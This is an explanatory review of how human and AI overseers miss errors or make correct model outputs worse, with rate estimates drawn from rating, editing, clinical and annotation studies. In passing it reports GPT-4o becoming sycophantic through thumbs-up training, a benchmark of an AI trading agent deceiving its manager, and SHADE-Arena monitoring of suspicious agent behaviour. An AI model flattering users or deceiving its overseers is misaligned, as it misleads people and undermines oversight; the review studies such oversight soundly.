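# Overseers who make correct model outputs worse

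## How overseers judge model outputs, and the two ways they go wrong

Overseeing an AI model means checking its outputs and acting on the verdict. The overseer may be a lawyer reading a clause that a language model drafted, a paid rater comparing two chatbot answers, or another AI model grading code. Each is an overseer because their judgement decides whether someone accepts the output, changes it, scores it or trains a model on it. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), this checking ultimately rests on human judgement today.

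Overseers are meant to catch wrong outputs, but they sometimes miss them. They can also make correct outputs worse, for example by rejecting a correct diagnosis, introducing an error while rewriting a sound paragraph, or ranking a worse answer above a better one.

### Four kinds of judgement

The simplest judgement is to approve or reject a single output. Chat applications collect such judgements through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and graders of mathematics mark answers correct or incorrect. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes algorithms that learn directly from single answers marked good or bad, and others that train a separate model to predict the mark. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model that used this thumbs feedback as an extra training signal, because a thumbs-down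 usually means something went wrong. But the feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks it probably helped make the model flatter its users, and the company began withdrawing the update within days.

An editor goes further and changes the output. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that one edit yields three kinds of training data. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate. The original and edited texts form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with the preferred one labeled (here, always the edited version). The amount of text the user changed can serve as a measure that training tries to reduce.

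All of this assumes that people edit because the response was deficient. The formal assumption in Misra and colleagues is weaker, roughly that users are more likely to turn a worse text into a better one than the reverse. That allows for occasional bad edits, but not for a user who habitually "fixes" one kind of correct answer. Such a user makes all three signals wrong, because the model gets an error to imitate, a preference for the error, and a penalty for the correct answer. *HelpSteer3* (2025), a collection of human feedback and edits, includes bad edits in which the annotator disregarded the written feedback and changed what they personally thought needed changing. It pairs these with good edits to teach a model the difference.

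Editing also covers pre-annotation, where an AI system proposes labels for documents and people correct them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) call changing a correct suggestion "overcorrection" and overlooking a mistake "undercorrection". They warn that the next generation of models can learn both kinds of error from the reviewed labels.

Overseers who score an output give it a number, often from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). Lambert explains that developers more often train on rankings than on the scores themselves. One simple way to convert scores into rankings is to pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one picked at random. If an overseer wrongly gives a correct answer a 2, it can therefore become the rejected answer in a pair.

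Raters can also compare two answers directly, which is the most common way to collect preferences. The form may offer several grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the result to one chosen and one rejected answer. If the rater picked the worse answer, the pair's label is flipped. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It only has to be better than the other answer, and both may be right or both wrong.

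### From judgements to training

Training a model by trial and error requires a score for every answer the model tries, which is far more scores than people can supply. Developers therefore often train a reward model to score answers in place of human raters. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train the reward model, which gives each answer a single number, higher for the kind of answer that raters preferred. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can only infer what is true from the raters' choices, so it learns their mistakes too.

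One variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often supply the score. AI judges now provide much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert notes, however, that the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

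### What counts as a right output

An overseer can make a correct output worse only if the task has a correct answer. Some outputs can be checked, such as a statement of who is president of the United States (Lambert's example), a sum, or a program with a precise specification.

Other outputs count as right because qualified people agree on them. For example, the only way to check whether a tissue sample shows disease may be to ask several pathologists. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which uses clinical case studies, treats either validation or expert consensus as the truth against which to measure human and AI decisions. Consensus is weaker than a proof, since experts sometimes change their minds together, but it is still a definite standard for judging whether an overseer made an output worse.

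Other judgments are matters of preference. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results; no fact determines which is better. Raters can still make mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, such as sloppiness or misread instructions, from genuine variation in what people like. A rater comparing the goldfish poems would make an error by clicking the wrong button, but not by preferring the plainer poem. The major public preference datasets hold only one person's label or a consensus label for each item, so errors are hard to distinguish from differences in taste afterwards.

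So a critic can clearly show that an overseer made an output worse when the answer is checkable or experts agree on it. In matters of preference, a critic can usually show only that the overseer ignored the instructions or has unusual taste. Many outputs mix these categories. If an edit makes the tone of a medical answer warmer but gets the dose wrong, the answer is worse even if readers prefer the new tone.

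### The two errors

Where there is a right answer, a verdict can fall into one of four cells.

| | Overseer judges it right | Overseer judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Output is wrong** | Missed error | Catch |

The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer judges to be wrong. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer judges to be wrong. The two rates have different denominators, so both can be high. For example, an overseer who rejects every output has a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

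*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, analyses this table with signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's ability from their strictness. In the theory's simplest form, each output arouses some suspicion, wrong outputs arouse more on average, and the overseer rejects any output that arouses more than a threshold amount. Ability is the distance between the average suspicion for right outputs and the average for wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. If that distance is 2 and the threshold is halfway between the averages, the overseer catches 84% of wrong outputs and rejects 16% of right ones. If the threshold is one standard deviation lower, the overseer catches 98% of wrong outputs but rejects half of the right ones. Telling an overseer to be more careful may only move the threshold. To reduce both errors together, the overseer has to get better at telling right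 outputs from wrong ones.

A false alarm is a judgement, separate from any action taken on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between monitoring (noticing a problem) and intervention (stopping, overriding or modifying the output). Imagine a reviewer who flags 10 of 100 right answers. A colleague clears six of them, the reviewer rewrites two into different but equally right answers, and the reviewer's changes make the last two wrong. The false-alarm rate is 10%, but the rate of harmful correction, *h*, is only 2%, because it counts only right outputs that are replaced by wrong or worse ones. Most harmful corrections presumably begin as false alarms, though an editor can also introduce an error while polishing an answer they consider sound.

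On yes-or-no questions, overruling a right answer means giving a wrong one. Campagner and colleagues study decisions of this kind and list "detrimental overriding", where the AI was right and the human stuck with a wrong judgement of their own. Their scheme also includes cases where the human and the AI were both right at first but the final decision was still wrong.

The eight false alarms in the example that didn't spoil an answer still wasted time. They can also do harm later if someone uses the reviewer's first verdicts as training data, because each one labels a correct answer as bad.

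### When review stops paying

Whether review raises accuracy depends on three numbers: the model's accuracy before review, *a*; the harmful-correction rate, *h*; and the repair rate, *c*, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer turns into right ones. The repair rate cannot exceed the catch rate, because spotting a mistake is no guarantee of fixing it. After review, the right outputs are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

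accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting the original accuracy *a* leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*, or repairs minus damage. Setting this to zero gives the break-even rate of harmful correction:

*h\** = *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

Above *h\**, the outputs would have been more accurate without review. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same identity for models that revise their own answers. Shi and colleagues instead use shares of all outputs. Their "opportunity" is the share where the human is right and the model is wrong, and their "risk" is the share where the model is right and the human is wrong. If the human's answer always replaces the model's, accuracy rises exactly when opportunity exceeds risk.

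In the table, the same reviewer checks the outputs of three models, repairing half of the wrong ones (*c* = 0.5) and spoiling 5% of the right ones.

| Model accuracy | Break-even rate *h\** | Repaired per 1,000 outputs | Spoiled per 1,000 outputs | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 150 | 35 | 81.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 98% | 1.0% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. They add 11.5 percentage points to the weakest model's accuracy and take 3.9 from the strongest's, because a better model leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Review starts to lower accuracy once the model's own accuracy exceeds *c*/(*c* + *h*), here about 91%. Adding similar reviewers in sequence does not help. By the algebra in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), accuracy converges on that same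 figure over repeated rounds with constant rates, so the 98% model's accuracy would fall towards 91%.

Two of Zhang's cases show how much the net effect of self-correction depends on initial accuracy. Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B, working on school mathematics problems, spoiled 19% of its right answers but still gained 25.5 points, because only 17% of its answers had been right at first. Llama-3.1-70B, on a reading test, spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers but lost 1.1 points. Its initial accuracy was 89%, and at that level spoiling more than 4.2% of right answers outweighs the corrections. Because the tasks differ, these results don't show which model is better at self-correction.

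Experiments with people fit the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on combining human and AI judgement. The combination did better than the human alone when the human was more accurate than the AI (an effect size of +0.46, in standard deviations), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). Because the meta-analysis compares different experiments rather than following one group of reviewers as their model improves, it supports the predicted crossover but does not quite demonstrate it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, describing a range of conditions in which the AI alone beats the human-AI team. By its estimates, GPT-4o falls within that range and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b is at its edge.

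The weakest assumption here is that the overseer's skill stays constant. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*. People may also stop looking for errors. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage can gradually reduce the human's corrections. But a reviewer who defers more will probably also spoil fewer correct outputs, which would lower *h*. The crossover depends only on the ratio of *h* to *c*, so halving both would not move it.

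The formula also gives a spoiled answer and a repaired one equal weight, though one often matters more than the other. A reviewer who blocks a harmless action by an AI agent wastes some time, while one who stops a dangerous action may prevent a disaster. Zhang includes a weight, λ, for the harm of one spoiled answer relative to the benefit of one repair, which makes the break-even rate *c*(1 − *a*)/(λ*a*). If a repair does ten times as much good as a spoiled answer does harm, the 98% model's reviewer can spoil about 10% of right outputs before review does more harm than good. If a spoiled answer does more harm than a repair does good, the limit falls below 1%.

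Rates that low are hard to measure because the answer key also contains errors. Shi and colleagues required the datasets in their test suite to have at least 90% label accuracy. Where the key is wrong, an overseer who properly corrects the model can appear to have spoiled a right answer. Errors in even a few percent of the key's entries could hide the difference between an overseer who spoils 0.5% of right outputs and one who spoils 2%.

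## How often reviewers reject or replace correct outputs

Some studies compare the model's answers with those of people who answered the same questions on their own. Others show people the model's output and record whether they object to it or what they change. Whether the reviewers saw the output matters for every rate below, because reading a correct answer is very different from having to find it alone.

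### People who answered without seeing the model's answer

The most detailed count comes from Shi and colleagues, who collected judgements from 416 paid online raters in July and August 2026. Their 3,957 items come from eight tests, and many resemble real oversight work, such as deciding whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Three raters answered each item, and their most common answer became the committee's answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the same items. In the condition relevant here, the raters worked unassisted and did not see either model's answer.

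Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items. On 15.5% of all items Sonnet was right and the committee was wrong, and on 12.7% it was the other way round. Replacing every Sonnet answer with the committee's would therefore have lost 15.5 points and gained 12.7:

65.3 − 15.5 + 12.7 = 62.5

That is the committees' own accuracy, 62.5%.

The committees failed on about 24% of the items that Sonnet got right (15.5/65.3) and succeeded on about 37% of those it got wrong. If their answers replaced Sonnet's, these would be the harmful-correction rate *h* and the repair rate *c*. At that repair rate, the break-even value of *h* is about 19%, so replacing every answer would have done slightly more harm than good. The results for Gemini were similar, with Gemini right and the committee wrong on 14.2% of items and the reverse on 13.2%.

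The damage would have been larger if the committees and Sonnet had found different items hard. The committees were wrong on 37.5% of all items but only 24% of those Sonnet got right, because the committees and Sonnet tended to fail on the same items.

The 24% is an estimate of the effect of replacing Sonnet's answers with the raters' answers. No rater actually overruled Sonnet, because none knew what it had answered. The estimate is probably too high for a reviewer who reads the model's answer first, since that reviewer may recognise a correct answer as correct. Raters in the study's other conditions, who saw AI suggestions, did get more of these items right.

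The committees' failure rate is probably too low an estimate for a single person working alone, because a committee outvotes some individual mistakes. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, the committees failed on 17% of the items that Sonnet got right, while individual raters failed on about 30%. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, committees failed on 13% of such items and individuals on 23%.

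The table breaks down the committee result by test for seven of the eight tests. It includes only the items that Shi and colleagues held out for evaluation. The counts are calculated from their published percentages.

| Test | Items | Sonnet right | Of these, committee wrong | Sonnet wrong, committee right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Aware (bias and fairness) | 58 | 49 | 31 (63%) | 4 |
| Attune (which reply a user preferred) | 412 | 220 | 100 (45%) | 70 |
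| BBEH-Safety (reasoning puzzles) | 238 | 117 | 49 (42%) | 27 |
| Liar's Bench (deceptive messages) | 371 | 173 | 54 (31%) | 55 |
| CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | 1,227 | 893 | 156 (17%) | 134 |
| FACTS (factual questions) | 240 | 195 | 26 (13%) | 24 |
| SafeAgentBench (unsafe robot tasks) | 511 | 400 | 18 (4.5%) | 51 |

The results differed most between the tests of bias and deception. Diff-Aware, the bias test, measures whether someone knows when it is correct to treat groups of people differently, with answers taken from legislation and medical sources. Using the committees' answers would have cut accuracy on it from 84% to 38%. On Liar's Bench, the deception test, using them would have made almost no difference, since the committees lost 54 right answers and corrected 55 wrong ones. In the eighth test, SHADE-Arena, the rater reads a record of an AI agent's work and judges whether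 the agent behaved suspiciously. The committees lost about a third of Sonnet's right verdicts on this test but corrected about half of its wrong ones.

In one part of Liar's Bench, overseers judge whether an AI trading agent is being deceptive in reports it sends to its manager after receiving insider tips. Sonnet raised more false alarms here than the committees did. It called 31 honest reports deceptive that the committees judged correctly, while the reverse happened with only two. But Sonnet also caught every deceptive report that the committees caught, plus four that they missed.

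On SafeAgentBench, the human committees were more suspicious than Sonnet. Among tasks that named specific objects and actions, they refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have let the robot carry out, but also 15 safe ones that Sonnet had rightly accepted. That trade-off seems worthwhile, unless safe requests are far more common in real use than in the test.

Even within one test, the risk of overruling the model can depend on the form of its answer. Each CulturalBench question has several proposed answers to mark true or false, and usually only one is true. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true and the committee disagreed, Sonnet was right 133 times and the committee 20. When Sonnet marked several as true, the committee was right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23.

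I would not put much weight on the exact figure for any one test.

Thirteen people gave all the unassisted answers for Diff-Aware, and eleven for SafeAgentBench, so the two extremes in the table may reflect those people as much as the tasks. Attune's answer key is the preference of the person who had the original conversation. The raters could not see the earlier part of that conversation, so some of their 45% comes from missing context or different taste. Shi and colleagues also chose tests on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to add. A current model would usually get a larger share of routine work right.

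### Experts who saw an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did show reviewers the output. Their AI judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted.

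An agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an objection. The experts objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Suppose someone had acted on every objection. Assume generously that every caught error would have been repaired, and pessimistically that every false alarm would have turned a correct score into a wrong one. Then *c* is 0.44 and *h* is 0.10, and review starts to lower accuracy once the AI's own accuracy exceeds

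0.44 / (0.44 + 0.10) ≈ 81%

Dong and colleagues counted a score as correct if it was within one point of their reference score. By that standard, their unaltered AI judge was right 92% of the time, and acting on every objection would have reduced this to about 86%. In the experiment itself, planted errors had lowered the AI's accuracy to about 75%, since 80 of the scores behind the two rates were correct and 26 were planted errors. Acting on every objection would instead have raised that accuracy to about 79%.

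The 81% threshold is rough. The researchers kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video, and an AI's natural errors may be harder to catch, which would lower the threshold. But a reviewer who objects to a correct score might change it by only one point, leaving it close enough to still count as correct, which would raise the threshold.

The experts rarely acted on their doubts. They revised their own scores in 17% of cases where the AI was right and in 21% of cases where the researchers had planted an error. Neither figure measures how often the experts made a correct AI output worse, because they were changing their own scores and not the AI's.

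The reference scores are also open to dispute. One researcher set them after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, which may favour the AI. But a reference based only on the experts' scores would have penalised the AI for correctly flagging a mistake in a video about cell division. The narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored it on their own.

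### Clinicians who edited drafts

Medicine has the most evidence on expert editing, although little of it counts the edits that did harm. OpenAI developed the HealthBench benchmark with 262 doctors and released it in May 2025. It compared models with physicians on 5,000 realistic medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors who wrote without AI help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians' answers. Scores had risen quickly, from 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.60 for o3.

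This fits the idea that review helps less as models improve, but it does not show that doctors made the newer answers worse. A doctor who writes a worse answer than o3 might still spot a mistake in o3's. The size of the models' lead is also open to doubt. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own, although OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Doctors also rarely write chat-style replies at work. The models in the comparison are now more than a year and a half old.

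In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) recorded what doctors change in a model's drafts. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to revise its draft.

The surgeons left most of the 144 drafts alone. They directly edited 34 (23.6%) and gave instructions for changing 51 (35.4%). The researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings, so only about a fifth of the changes fixed something wrong or ambiguous.

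Some of those fixes mattered. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye, although some standard steps use needles. Another advised six hours without food, which suits general anaesthesia, but a surgeon said two hours is enough for the local anaesthetic normally used. Other edits are harder to judge. One surgeon deleted a warning that medication given during surgery might cause drowsiness. The shorter answer is easier to read, but a patient who planned to drive home might have needed the warning.

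Other doctors then rated the finished answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for answers written from scratch, 7 for directly edited drafts and 5 for drafts revised by instruction. Starting from a draft therefore seems to have been safer than writing from scratch. But nobody rated the drafts before the doctors edited them, so the number of edits that made a good draft worse is unknown.

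Some smaller kinds of damage did occur. Nine answers in the direct-editing condition contained informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes. In five cases the model misapplied a surgeon's instruction, for example by deleting the second sentence when asked to remove the third. The interface highlighted each change, which helped the surgeons notice and undo such mistakes.

The right answer also sometimes varied between doctors. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. A surgeon who normally recommends two weeks left this unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". If the surgeon had changed it, one defensible answer would have replaced another, and a strict comparison with either answer would have counted the other as an error.

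In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied real edits to notes from 30,000 patient visits, which an AI product had drafted after listening to the consultations. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contain at least one edit that the model's inputs do not support. An AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers manually reviewed a random 20 of those and judged 80% to be true cases. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. Because the researcher reviewed only 20 notes, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 54%.

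An unsupported edit may still be correct, because the clinician may have examined the patient or seen a laboratory result that the model didn't have. The 45% is therefore the share of notes with edits that the model's evidence didn't support, and it is unknown how often the clinician was wrong.

Jeong and colleagues also worked with hospital discharge summaries, but had no real edits for them. They had a language model simulate the edits, using details from summaries clinicians had written. Their data therefore cannot show how often clinicians add errors or unsupported claims to AI-drafted discharge summaries.

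Another common edit changes how certain a note sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts of visit notes with the final versions and finds that clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it. Some eye surgeons wanted less hedging because they thought patients needed definite answers. Counting these edits does not show which ones improved the notes, since adding or removing hedging can make a note more or less accurate. For example, adding "possible" makes a note less accurate if the diagnosis is confirmed, but more accurate if it is a guess.

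### Older experiments on human-AI teams

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, described in the previous section, predates most of these studies and is the best-known evidence that people can make AI decisions worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* calls this pattern *verschlimmbessern*, a German word for making something worse by trying to improve it.

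The article gives examples from baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews. In one study of lung cancer scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI about 80%, and radiologists working with the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone. People in such experiments usually receive the AI's advice before making a final decision, which is closer to real review than the unassisted rating in Shi and colleagues' work. But the experiments mostly involve choosing between a few labels, and some used simulated advice, so they are better evidence about how people treat advice than about how often a reviewer would worsen the output of a current language model.

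A team's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the AI's right answers reviewers made wrong. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right and the team gets 75. The team would get that score if the reviewer fixed none of the AI's 20 errors and spoiled 5 of its 80 right answers (about 6%), or if the reviewer fixed 10 errors and spoiled 15 right answers (about 19%).

### Why there is no single rate

In Shi and colleagues' results, people would have lost between 4.5% and 63% of right answers depending on the test, a 14-fold difference with the same model and the same source of raters. An average across tests therefore depends mostly on how many items of each kind the researchers included. Small technical choices can also affect the results. On CulturalBench, the researchers' software at first discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because raters had not typed them in the exact format it required.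 Fixing this removed most of the apparent benefit of one kind of AI assistance on that test.

Reviewers also differ greatly in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) measures how clinicians replace everyday words in AI-drafted notes. In the section on the patient's history, the median clinician's edits left 8 fewer everyday terms. A small cluster of 28 heavy editors had an average net loss of 133 terms, probably because they restructured whole drafts. A clinic with several such editors could have a very different rate of harmful correction from one with none, even if both used the same AI.

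The published rates also count different things, so their average would not describe any actual reviewer. An expert who objects to a score may not have changed it, and a clinician who adds an unsupported detail may not have made a mistake. Shi and colleagues' raters gave wrong answers without ever seeing the correct ones that their answers would have replaced.

Much expert work has no answer key. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields assessed 40 data analyses without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Three reviewers judged each analysis, and on average they found no major methodological error in 69%. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which implies that two reviewers of the same analysis disagreed roughly 40% of the time. If each analysis either had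 a major error or did not, at least a fifth of the verdicts were wrong. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how many were false alarms and how many were missed errors.

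## Why reviewers change what was right: misreading, overconfidence and distrust

A reviewer may reject a correct output because they misunderstood it, because they trust their own answer too much, or because they distrust AI. The remedy depends on the cause. Teaching a rule helps reviewers who don't know it, but not those who would have rejected the AI's answer anyway. Reviewers in the experiments below were rarely asked why they objected, so the cause must be inferred from indirect evidence, such as which outputs they reject and what happens when the task changes.

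### Misreading the task

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table of emissions and a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the "AI" suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

One table came from the technology company BlackBerry. The suggested figure was correct, but only 21% of workers recognized that. They needed to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method reflects the company's own electricity contracts. A company that buys renewable power can therefore report two very different but legitimate figures.

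Random guessing would have given the right verdict half the time, so a score of 21% means that most workers were not guessing and that something about the table led them to the same wrong verdict. A second opinion from a similar worker would not have helped much. If three workers had voted, each with an independent 21% chance of being right, the majority would have been right only 11% of the time.

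The wrong figures that workers missed in the experiment suggest the same gap in knowledge. Workers caught 82% of simple copying errors, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke a reporting rule, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. People who do not understand a rule can accept figures that break it and reject figures that follow it.

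Trying harder may not help either. Half of the workers were offered a bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. The bonus was only £0.75, so this is a weak test of whether money helps. Workers spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest that people who look at a table for a long time may start to see errors that aren't there, or may flag a figure to be safe when unsure.

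A single misunderstood item can dominate a measured false-alarm rate. Beck and colleagues scored each worker on seven tables. Three had correct suggestions, and the BlackBerry table appears to have been one of them. If so, it alone added about 26 percentage points to the average false-alarm rate (79% divided by three). The experiment cannot show whether the AI label contributed to the mistake, because every worker saw a suggestion.

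Missing knowledge may also explain the worst result in Shi and colleagues' study. Unassisted committees failed on 63% of the bias questions that Claude Sonnet answered correctly. When other raters answered these questions with AI-written suggestions, committee accuracy rose by more than 30 points. Such a large gain would be surprising if stubbornness or dislike of AI had caused most of the original errors.

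Some wrong verdicts are slips, where the reviewer means to give one answer but enters the other. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 online participants questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and then answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In 72 cases the participant's final answer was right although the model had originally been wrong. The researchers read these conversations and the participants' notes, and found four cases in which the participant had apparently meant to choose the other answer.

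Those four slips helped, but slips can just as easily spoil a right answer. In the 192 cases where the model was originally wrong, 120 participants' answers stayed wrong and four became right by accident, a slip rate of about 3% (4 of 124). At that rate, slips would have spoiled roughly 15 right answers elsewhere in the experiment. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a reviewer who slips 3% of the time would exceed the break-even rate for a very accurate model.

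### Overconfidence

Recchia and colleagues' experiment also gives an idea of how many right answers people lose when they question a model. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, so copying those answers would have earned a participant 75%. After talking to the model, participants scored 71% on average.

The 192 participants answered 768 questions in total, and the model had originally been right on 576 of them. Participants scored 71%, or about 545 correct final answers. Of these, 72 were corrections of the model's errors, and the model had also been right on the other 473 or so. Participants therefore got about 100 of the 576 questions wrong that the model had got right (18%), and corrected 72 of its 192 wrong answers (38%).

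In some of the 100 cases, participants may have followed the model rather than overruled it, because GPT-3.5 sometimes changed its answer in conversation. In 20 of the 72 successful corrections, it argued for the right answer after getting the question wrong earlier. It presumably sometimes did the reverse, leading a participant away from an answer it had originally got right.

Participants also stated their confidence before the conversation began. Their first answers were right 55% of the time overall and 60% of the time when they thought they were doing better than guessing. Their confidence was therefore only a weak sign that they were right.

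Suppose such a participant disagrees with a model that is right 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent of the model's. With two possible answers, exactly one of them must be right. The chance that it is the participant is

(0.60 × 0.25) / (0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75) = 1/3

If participants always insisted on their own answer, they would make two right answers wrong for every wrong one they fixed. People can do this kind of damage by giving too much weight to even a slight feeling of knowing.

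Participants gave these confidence ratings before they saw the model's answer, so the ratings do not show how sure people feel when they overrule it. One case in Shi and colleagues' records comes closer. Three raters had to name a Danish film director born in a particular year. Gemini, the assisting model, had reached the correct final answer, but the raters saw only partly completed steps towards it. Each named a different wrong director, with stated confidence of 50%, 0% and 50%. They were unsure of their answers, so overconfidence does not explain this failure, though one question is weak evidence of how sure reviewers usually feel.

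#### Does questioning a right answer make people abandon it?

Some evidence seems to show people talking themselves out of right answers. In the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Across 399 attempts at factual knowledge questions, participants averaged 4.5 turns when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Each additional turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and participants who asked the model nothing did best.

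This correlation does not prove that questioning the model did any harm, because nobody assigned people at random to take more or fewer turns, and people probably take more when a question is difficult. If people took two turns on familiar questions and got 90% right, but took seven on unfamiliar ones and got 50% right, longer conversations would go with lower accuracy even if no turn changed anyone's answer.

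Recchia and colleagues similarly suggest that people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Two other results fit this explanation. Bowman and colleagues also tested people on long stories that they did not have time to read in full, so prior knowledge was little use, and found no significant relationship between the number of turns and accuracy. The pattern was also absent from Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, for which they deliberately chose questions that few participants could answer unaided.

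The reanalysis also counts only whether the final answer was right, so it doesn't distinguish people who questioned a wrong answer from the model and failed to correct it from people who abandoned a right one. To measure the effect of questioning, researchers would have to vary the number of turns at random and count the two outcomes separately.

#### Confidence in the model instead

Reviewers can also become too confident in the AI, which mainly causes missed errors. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and the participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

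Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A reviewer who starts out suspicious of a right answer might show the same bias against it, but the experiment did not test this.

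Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to research, intended to help them find errors. They gained less confidence in the model's right answers than those without the list, but just as much in its wrong ones, so the list seems to have made people more doubtful only when the model was right. Subject experts later examined the lists for the twelve questions the model got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

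The extra doubt rarely changed the outcome. Participants with the checklist scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. A checklist with better questions might expose more errors, but this result is a reason not to assume that more checking will make people doubt only the wrong answers.

### Distrust

Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their workers about AI and automation one week before the emissions task. The more sceptical half rejected more correct AI figures than workers who liked AI, but they also missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who liked AI, so a typical team of online annotators may lean towards trusting the AI.

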